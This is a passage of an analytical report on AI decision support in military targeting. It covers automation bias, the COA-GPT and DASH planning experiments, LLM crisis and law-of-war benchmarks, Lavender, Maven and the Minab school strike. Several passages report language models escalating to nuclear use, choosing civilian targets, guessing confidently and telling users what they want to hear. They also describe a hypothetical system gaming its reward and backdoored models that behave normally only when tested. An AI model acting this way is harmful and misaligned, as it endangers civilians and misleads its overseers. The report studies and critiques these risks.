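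The same review found that independent checking was among the most effective remedies. The check has to use different evidence. Four people on the *Vincennes* believed that the airliner was descending, but their agreement was weak evidence if three had heard it from the fourth. Crowe wanted a senior officer to confirm or correct any report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire, but he also thought it impossible to double-check everything in combat. Checking is much more practical for a building on tomorrow's target list than for an aircraft nine miles away.

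Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because people who keep checking suggestions and finding them correct may come to see checking as a waste of time.

More accurate software can be safer overall even if it makes its users complacent. Suppose one system makes 200 mistakes in 1,000 suggestions and its wary users catch 70% of them, which leaves 60. A better system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 suggestions and its complacent users catch only 20%, which leaves 16. The danger is that an official will assume the better system's users still catch 70%, and so expect six mistakes to get through instead of 16.

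### Human approval as a safeguard

Armies often respond to worries about AI by promising that a person will approve every strike. The experiments give some support for relying on that approval, since soldiers and cadets did not simply accept whatever the software suggested. But they tested approval under favourable conditions. In the aircraft task, participants had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas an officer approving a target usually sees the recommendation first and may never form a separate opinion. Having officers record their own judgement before they see the software's could be a simple safeguard, but none of these experiments compared judging first with seeing the advice first.

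The participants also saw every case, one at a time. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that AI can determine which options reach a commander before anyone weighs the alternatives, and the commander's approval cannot correct for options that were left out.

The evidence also doesn't show how well people review a large volume of recommendations. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and contained ten decisions. Suppose an officer reviews 200 recommendations in a day and 10 of them are wrong. At the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3%, the officer would miss about one wrong recommendation a day, and at the public's rate about two. Nobody knows whether either rate would hold over 200 cases. Spending five minutes on each would take almost 17 hours, so even an officer who didn't get tired would have to spend less time on some.

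Airport security services insert images of fake weapons among scans of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A military headquarters could similarly insert false targets during exercises and compare how many its officers catch in the first hour and in the tenth.

The pressure of rank is harder to simulate in an experiment. A cadet who disagreed with the algorithm only had to click the other answer, with no superior waiting for the result, whereas a captain on a night shift may have to tell a colonel that a target is wrong after the colonel's own staff has put it on the list.

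## Tests of AI planning tools and language models

When planning software is wrong more often, more depends on the officer who checks its output. Testers can measure its errors by giving it problems they control, but they must first decide what counts as a good plan.

### How COA-GPT writes and scores a plan

COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, was an early attempt to have a language model write courses of action (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024). It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo without retraining it. The prompt contained excerpts from military doctrine, the mission, a description of the terrain, and the type and coordinates of every friendly and enemy unit. Another version also accepted a map image. The model returned a name for the plan, a short description of the strategy, and one command for each unit, such as moving to a point and attacking anything on the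 way. A person could then ask for changes in plain English.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by bridge, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The game's built-in software controlled the enemy, which mostly waited in fixed positions near the crossings and fired at whatever came within range.

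A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge. Goecks and Waytowich also counted losses on each side separately. They report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than the alternatives they tested, a human expert and programs that learn by trial and error.

Two hypothetical plans show what the score leaves out. In the first, the force attacks head-on, while in the second it goes around the enemy, and most of the enemy withdraw and abandon the objective.

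| | Head-on attack | Outflanking move |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly units across the river | 16 (+160) | 16 (+160) |
| Enemy units destroyed | 15 (+150) | 5 (+50) |
| Friendly units lost | 8 (−80) | 1 (−10) |
| Score | 230 | 200 |

A commander who mainly wanted the ground would choose the outflanking move, which captures it with seven fewer units lost. The head-on attack scores higher because the attacker gets no points for enemy units that run away. The published scoring rules also list no points for reaching the objective. Losing one unit to destroy one enemy unit scores zero, which is a judgement about the value of soldiers' lives that can't be derived from a simulation.

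Gallitelli compares the count of enemy losses to the body count in Vietnam. He objects that the score leaves out civilian harm, the will of the enemy and the population, and long-term consequences. In the simulation, the planner knows the exact position of every unit, so plans that work there may fail in a real battle.

Gallitelli is right about the omissions, but his comparison with Vietnam goes too far. The body count was harmful mainly because officers' careers depended on it. Goecks and Waytowich used the score only to grade finished plans, not to train the language model. The danger would arise if a staff generated dozens of plans and automatically chose the one with the highest score. Gallitelli counts this ability to generate dozens of plans among the system's main advantages, since a human staff usually has time for only two or three.

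Gallitelli's proposed successor to COA-GPT would attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to each plan, and revise orders during the battle. COA-GPT's units kept their first order unless someone issued a new plan, and Gallitelli links this to heavier friendly losses than under programs that updated orders continuously. To address the problem of a passive enemy, *IFPV* (2026) describes a planner that tests its plans against a simulated opponent as well as checking them against fixed rules. These changes should make plans more robust, but they would not fix the omissions, because an uncertainty range for the number of tanks destroyed gives no information about civilians.

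The Army has continued to develop COA-GPT. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), it was part of a large exercise in California in July 2026, and leaders can now direct it by drawing on a shared map. The announcement gives no figures for the quality of COA-GPT's plans.

### People against software in the DASH experiments

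The US Air Force has published figures from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of two-week experiments that began in 2025. Companies wrote planning software, and military crews worked on the same kinds of problem with and without it. The Air Force said that the software made planning seven times faster in the first experiment without increasing mistakes. The next two experiments gave more detailed results.

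| | DASH-2, July 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose weapons for given targets | Write whole courses of action, from airstrikes to protecting a drifting ship |
| People alone | 3 options in about 16 minutes | About 19 minutes, with 48% of options viable |
| Software | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Under a minute, with 97% of the best tool's options viable |

Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, told reporters that the options from DASH-2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that he described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Henley's official Air Force article, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), however, reports that the software was as accurate as people.

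Both statements can be true if people also made many mistakes. But a tool that is as accurate as people can still need more checking, because it produces more solutions. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, as saying that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. He also said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions to a problem would be bad. Nobody would read all 300, so the important figure is how many of the top few are valid, which the published results don't include.

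Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported the much better results from DASH-3. Part of the change may be real progress, but Ohlund gave other reasons for the gap between software and people in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). Most of the participants had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. The crews had about 20 pages of unfamiliar data to read beforehand, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. Ohlund said that people, unlike the computer, forgot or misremembered the data.

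The company with the 97% tool had also cleaned all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a war, somebody would have to do this again whenever the data changed. The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, and choosing the best tool after the test tends to overstate how well it performs. The official account does not give the number of plans used to calculate either percentage, and 97% could mean 32 plans out of 33.

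The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. The test was therefore a poor check on whether developers had fixed the kind of weather mistake that Claude described in the DASH-2 plans.

The experiment supports using software to draft plans from well-prepared data. Real crews face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool that stores every missile's range would help them. But the experiment does not show that software plans twice as well as officers doing the work they trained for. "Viable" means only that a plan could be carried out, not that it was a good idea. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

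In May 2026 the Air Force connected tools from different companies, so that one identified objects, another matched them with available forces and a third wrote courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain whose team used to need 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could do five or six in that time with the software. The Air Force had not finished analysing the data. Connecting tools gives errors more chances to spread. If each of three steps is right 97% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the chain is right about 91% of the time. At the same rate, the 13 steps that the Air Force's method needs for an executable plan would all be right about 67% of the time.

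Another DASH experiment followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no new comparison of viability, but it quotes Ohlund as saying that future problems will have "no perfect answer". Those problems will be more like a commander's real work, but the answers will be much harder to score.

### Language models in simulated crises

Responses to political crises are even harder to grade, so researchers mostly look for behaviour that almost anyone would consider dangerous. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each play eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated in some way, often unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models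 with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed in particular actions, and could be more aggressive.

Kenneth Payne tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games against each other. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and none ever chose to give in. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also cite research in which leading models showed a pronounced bias towards escalation under time pressure in simulated nuclear crises.

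Two generations of models have now shown escalation, although the games differ too much to compare their escalation rates. Playing a president in a game is also a different task from drafting options for a staff. Still, a commander who asks for options during a real crisis will probably be short of time, so any test should include time pressure.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose in 90 simulations set in three regions. All three models chose to attack civilian objects, which breaks the legal rule that attackers must distinguish these from military ones. Breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. On the study's scale of simulated civilian casualties, the average harm per turn rose from 16.5 early in the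 crisis to 27.7 later, an increase that a single-question test would have missed.

Drinkall used several regions to check for regional bias. If the runs were divided evenly, each model had only ten runs per region, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. The study tested ordinary commercial models, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how specially adapted military systems would behave.

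A larger test in early 2026 found that newer models still produced plans that broke the law of war, though the best models produced far fewer of them. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 tactical problems based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The table shows four of the models, with plan quality scored from 0 to 1.

| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Plan quality in open country | Plan quality in cities |
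|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, which runs on a laptop | 31% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Even 92% compliance would mean four unlawful recommendations in every 50 decisions with a legal constraint. Small models matter because a unit that loses its connection may have to rely on a small model. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to run faster cut its compliance from 31% to 7.5%.

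Most violations seemed to happen because a model failed to notice that a legal rule applied. This is fairly encouraging, because staff can list the protected sites for the model, and step-by-step reasoning reduced violations. Refusals did not reliably indicate caution. The commercial models refused every problem based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar. An officer could therefore find that a tool that works in one theatre refuses requests in another.

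A weakness of these scores is that three of the nine language models being tested also did the marking, using checklists that military lawyers had helped to write. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on the practices of human wargame umpires for ways to improve such marking. The study that produced the scores also had no officers solve the same problems, so it can't show whether people would have done better in cities. None of these studies covers the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

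### Confident guesses

The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, set to maximum effort, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%. It calls this measure the "hallucination rate", which is easily mistaken for the share of all answers that are false.

Suppose two models each get 1,000 questions. The first answers 700 correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 300, or 177 questions, so about 20% of its answers are wrong. The second answers only 500 correctly, gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, or 20 questions, and leaves 480 unanswered, so about 4% of its answers are wrong. The first model would be more useful for suggesting ideas that someone will check, and the second for filling in a target's details.

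Neither figure applies directly to a staff tool, because the test measures factual knowledge, whereas a planning tool usually works from documents that the staff supplies. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in DASH-3, where the tools worked from a prepared package of data. The guessing rate matters when the supplied documents have a gap. If none of them gives the weight limit of a bridge, a tool that tends to guess might supply a plausible number and plan a tank route over the bridge.

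CSET warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it. An officer can't detect this from the tone, because a sound plan and an invented one may be equally well written. A staff could test for it fairly easily by deleting a bridge's weight limit from an exercise and checking whether the tool requests it. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a larger scale, removing between 20% and 80% of the sentences from each problem, and found that performance fell severely.

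### How an old error could get into a new system

Critics of military AI often argue that it has the same faults as the body count. Li and colleagues, for example, warn that optimising for enemy casualties or captured ground could repeat the mistakes of attrition warfare. There are four likely places for this error to enter the system.

Training data can be a source of error. CSET notes that enemy deception and the placement of sensors can skew data about war. In Li and colleagues' test, all nine models did best on wars between states, which the researchers suggest is because such wars dominate history books and doctrine manuals. That explanation is plausible but unproven, since insurgencies may be harder for everyone.

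Human error can enter a system more directly through its labels, the answers that developers give it to learn from. Suppose a developer trains a model on reports from South Vietnamese hamlets and uses the old letter grades as the correct answers. If the advisers who assigned them were too optimistic, the model will learn to be too optimistic. Copying their mistakes will also raise its score on any test that uses the same grades.

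Developers may also reward the wrong result. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a system that learns to select low-value targets that are easy to confirm. Suppose every strike succeeds, but analysts can confirm only 30% of hits on hidden command posts and 90% of hits on lorries. A system rewarded for confirmed hits will choose lorries, even if a command post is worth ten times as much. Researchers have seen similar failures in experiments with advanced models, but this military case is hypothetical.

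A benchmark can affect which product a buyer chooses even when training was sound. If one planner produces 97% viable plans and another 93%, a buyer who measures only viability will choose the first and never learn that 20% of its plans broke the law, compared with 5% of the other's. Li and colleagues say that earlier military benchmarks failed to measure legality because they did not treat the law as a firm limit.

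COA-GPT's score could do harm only at this last stage, because it wasn't used in the model's training. The inheritance argument is therefore useful as a list of things to check, but it doesn't show that every AI planner has the fault. Developers can relabel data, change a reward or add a legal test, as Li and colleagues did, but adding information that nobody recorded is much harder.

### Reading what older systems discarded

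AI might also recover information that older scoring systems discarded. The clerk in the invented brigade had to turn "two shots, possibly hunters" into "small-arms fire" because the form had no other option. A language model can read the sergeant's original words. Wood and colleagues describe commercial software that searches text for signs of an enemy's location and intentions, and lets officers ask questions in plain English. A general could ask which of 200 battalion reports mention soldiers who had stopped trusting their officers, which equipment counts don't record.

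Language models can use written reports, which is a serious argument against the idea that computers must reduce war to numbers. But they can use only what someone wrote down, and frightened villagers may tell a sergeant nothing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may also produce the answers its users want, which would add to the optimism already common in written reports. Wood and colleagues note that journalists often repeat manufacturers' marketing with little scrutiny.

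Officials who use these tools have had mixed results. *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, as saying that automated target recognition has "earned its place". Damchik also said that AI helps analysts search data faster, but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today". This is one official's opinion, but it fits the other evidence, and it is much easier to check whether a picture shows a tank than whether a garrison's morale is falling.

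An army could test the claim about free text by giving a model reports written before a past battle and asking it to predict which units would hold. If its predictions were better with the reports than with troop numbers alone, the text would have added useful information. The test would not be valid if the model had memorised the battle's outcome. Li and colleagues removed names and discarded problems that models appeared to have memorised, but their more rigorous check for memorised text worked only on models whose internal probabilities they could see. It would be safer to use recent reports that no model has been trained on.

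### What to require before use

Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the American directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support systems. They want the Pentagon to test these systems in realistic simulations, including under time pressure and in crises that could escalate, and to measure whether the software follows its operators' intentions. Suppliers would have to show that their products resist tampering, provide a readable and faithful record of their reasoning, and declare where that record is incomplete.

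CSET puts more of the responsibility on the units that use the software. Commanders would decide in advance when and where it may be used, operators in lethal roles would have to pass an exam, and units would need regular recertification. Each unit would also have an officer to record the system's failures. This would catch problems that appear only in the field, but some failures would do harm before they were recorded.

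The ICRC is more doubtful about what testing can achieve. It warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers cannot anticipate, and that an enemy's deception can quickly make training data obsolete. It therefore wants users to have another source to check each output against, and enough time to think. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that someone could also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger.

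The DASH results suggest that a contract should require the supplier to report how many plans the testers marked, and how many of the top-ranked ones were valid, on problems the supplier had not seen before. The tests should use the unit's own untidy data, with some of it missing, and compare the software with officers who know the job.

The tests would also have to be repeated whenever the software changed. The Army designed COA-GPT so that researchers can easily replace its components, including the AI. They could install a better model, but the old model's test results would not apply to it.

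## AI targeting systems in use: Gaza and Iran

Israel has used AI to help choose targets in Gaza since October 2023, and the United States used it to plan and fight its war against Iran in 2026. Outsiders cannot test these systems as they would a commercial language model. Public knowledge of them comes from satellite images, leaks about a Pentagon investigation into the bombing of a school, and officers who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously.

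### How Lavender turns a score into a target

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings to bomb, while Lavender rates people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and the new system had produced 100 in a day. Neither number shows how many of the targets were correct.

The fullest account of Lavender is an investigation by Yuval Abraham, published by +972 magazine in April 2024 and based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, developers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same traits, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed wing. Officers set a threshold, and people who scored above it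 were added to a list of potential targets, which had 37,000 names at its peak.

The length of the list depended on the score threshold. One officer told Abraham that superiors constantly demanded more targets, and that the army lowered the threshold for attack on days when there weren't enough high-scoring people. A hypothetical territory with a million adults, 30,000 of them fighters, illustrates the possible effect of lowering the threshold.

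| Threshold | Fighters listed | Other people listed | Share of the list who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 15,000 | 1,000 | 6% |
| Low | 24,000 | 10,000 | 29% |

Lowering the threshold adds 18,000 names, and half of them belong to people who are not fighters. The error rate is much higher among these names than in the original list because they have lower scores. An officer who still quoted the 6% error rate measured at the high threshold would greatly understate the errors in the expanded list, even though the software had not changed.

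Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10%. This figure came from a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army approved wide use of the list. If the rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. But if the check covered 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be about 7% to 14%. The result would also apply only to the threshold in use at the time.

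The reviewers also needed a definition of a Hamas operative. One source said the training data included civil defence workers, so the system could list people like them. The error rate also does not count bystanders. According to the same investigation, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed wings had no women. This check would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male civilian such as an ambulance driver.

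The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The Washington Post wrote in December 2024 that the rules required human-gathered intelligence to support an algorithm's prediction, though the army had cut the requirement from two items to one at the start of the war. If units followed that rule, the reported 20-second reviews may have been only the last step of a longer process. The accounts may also describe different units or weeks. Without records of who checked what, outsiders cannot tell how common the shortest reviews were.

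### What Maven combines and recommends

The American Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, covers more of the targeting process than Lavender. It grew out of software that searched drone video for possible militant hideouts. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can now ask for a type of target, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank the results by strategic importance. The system can also review damage reports after an attack.

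The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes Maven as combining surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data in one display. Before the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by priority. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that Maven helps staff work out which munitions and how much fuel a strike needs. Anthropic's language model, Claude, scans and summarises documents for Maven.

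The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency is that 20 people did the work of 2,000. It comes from a 2024 CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose users compared their own output with that of a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure measures how many targets a staff can process, not how many it gets right. Some of the reduction in staff is harmless, because software can replace people who used to copy coordinates from one program to another. But a larger staff also has more chances to notice errors. If 20 people on 12-hour shifts had to review 1,000 targets in a day, each person would have about 14 minutes per target without a break. On the same shifts, 2,000 people would have 24 person-hours for each target.

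Much less has been published about accuracy. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that people in the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the 2026 version. They also measure tank recognition, which is a different task from checking whether a database entry is out of date.

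### A thousand targets in a day

Every American combatant command already had Maven licences when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in March that AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds.

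These figures do not show how many targets the software found by itself. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades. Many of the suggested targets may therefore have come from those lists, and the software may only have ranked them and turned them into a plan.

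Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. The course of the war partly supports this view. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and few tanker crews dared to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. A high strike rate may still have been useful at first, for instance if it destroyed launchers before they could fire. Judging whether destroying 13,000 targets would make Iran give in was outside the targeting software's role.

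The count of targets struck can also include mistakes. A missile strike that destroys a listed building adds one to the total, regardless of who was inside. Cooper and other officials have publicised the number of targets struck and the speed of the work, but have not given a comparable figure for how many of those targets matched their description on the list.

### A naval base that became a school

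On the first morning of the war, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were phoning parents to collect their children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present and that three missiles hit the compound in quick succession.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from old data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The data labelled the building a military target because the building had once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy.

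Satellite images show the change of use clearly, and an analyst noticed it years before the strike.

| Date | At the site | In American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound | The building is classed as a naval facility |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrances | No change |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | No change |
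| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes this in a separate intelligence tool |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people appear to be playing in the courtyard | The target database still lists a military site |

The images of children playing come from CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* also found public evidence that the building was a school, including a business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the pupils.

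The analyst's note never reached the people who chose the targets. According to The Decoder's summary of a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, the tool containing the note was not linked to the official target database. Staff looked at the building several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry.

That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. The DIA is replacing it with MARS, a more automated database that is years behind schedule. Congressional auditors pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. Outdated target data had also been a problem in other wars. In the mid-2010s, some of the data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

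Each potential target has a reference number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. According to the Washington Post, either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry. Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea, according to the New York Times. An entry for a minor naval building could therefore go unexamined for years until a president suddenly made the Iranian navy a main target.

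### The missed checks

Any database with thousands of sites will have some outdated entries, and armies have procedures for catching them. In July CNN reported that both MIDB and MARS had contained warnings that information on Iranian targets needed checking before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as part of the platform staff used to develop targets. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

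The fullest summary of that report is *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), an article from China's state news agency. It describes how the staff ran out of time while Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets. Analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile threats to American forces, and many less urgent targets still had old data when the attack began.

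Checking the launchers first was sensible, because they could move and kill Americans, but that does not explain why commanders kept unchecked targets on the list for the opening day. A fixed naval building would probably still have been there a week later, so they could have postponed the strike to give an analyst time to look at a recent photograph.

Commanders could also order target vetting, an optional step in American doctrine that reviews whether the underlying intelligence is correct. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. Central Command did carry out some review. Albergotti reports that people would normally look over each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images if something looked wrong. However,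 a reviewer without the old images would have had little reason to request that comparison.

Another safeguard is the no-strike list, which names hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams that help compile it by 90%. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the list, and that the list had been known to be out of date while he was there. The cuts removed people who might have found the school, but the database had been wrong for years under earlier administrations.

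If four independent checks each catch 80% of outdated targets, only about one in 600 gets through, but if all four rely on the same database entry, one in five gets through. At Minab, the independent evidence was the 2019 note, the recent satellite images and the school's website, and none of it seems to have reached the people approving the strike.

Some staff had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data. If so, this was automation bias by omission, which the West Point experiment could not measure. A missing warning is harder to catch than wrong advice because the officer has nothing to examine. The expectation fits poorly with CNN's account, in which the databases did give warnings. Junior staff may have relied on Maven while their superiors overrode the older systems.

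### How many people died

Published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200.

| Source of the figure | Reported deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian government, early count | More than 150 |
| Airwars, a London group that documents civilian casualties | 157 to 168 |
| United Nations mission | 157 |
| Just Security | At least 165 |
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reports it | 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 |

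AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) gave the early count and noted that AFP reporters could not reach the site to verify it. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives the UN figure. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children, and Yuan gives nearly 200.

Part of the confusion is over the number 168, which the Associated Press reports as Iranian state media's count of all the dead and CNN reports as the number of children alone. Airwars spent months matching public information and identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children and 34 adults. This supports reading 168 as the total, because 168 children would be 45 more than Airwars could identify. But its list may be incomplete, because explosions left many bodies unrecognisable, Iran shut down the internet that day, and families feared punishment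 for talking to foreigners.

### Human error or AI

Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school.

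The Kosovo war provides good evidence for the human explanation, because nearly the same error occurred there without a language model. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

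Later accounts gave AI a larger role. O'Connor writes that media reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person may have had only Maven's recommendation and an old database entry to go on.

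Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data. That is reasonable insofar as the company doesn't maintain the DIA's records, but it is a weaker defence of Maven, which turns those records into ranked recommendations. Palantir could have designed Maven to show the age of each entry beside its rank, and a buyer could have demanded this. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

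The explanations are largely compatible. The false entry came from people and an old database. Maven did not create it, but may have helped bring it into a strike plan with a thousand others, leaving less time for verification. Commanders then chose to go ahead despite the warnings. AI may have contributed mainly by making so many strikes possible on the first day. If Central Command had planned 100 strikes instead of 1,000, the same number of analysts could have spent ten times as long on each, though a hurried command without AI could also have skipped the checks, as in Belgrade.

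Whether a strike is legal does not depend on who or what proposed the target. Human Rights Watch (2026) says attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Public photographs and a visible playground make it hard to argue that verification was impossible. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### The unpublished investigation

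The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026, nine months after the strike. After an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two of the three stages of battle damage assessment within a week. Those stages cover basic questions, such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the available intelligence and judge how the strike affected the wider mission.

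An American official told Cohen that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time. Cohen's sources disagreed, and said that such a gap was unprecedented after a noteworthy strike. The first two stages would be unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because the missile apparently did hit the building on the list. The third stage is when analysts would be most likely to ask whether the building belonged on the list.

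The Pentagon's leaders had reasons to avoid another such review. In 2025 a third-stage assessment contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Hegseth and the White House were furious when it became public, and the DIA's director later lost his job. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, other officers could easily conclude that unwelcome damage assessments would hurt their careers. That gave them a reason not to examine the damage at all, whereas officers in Vietnam had a reason to exaggerate the body count.

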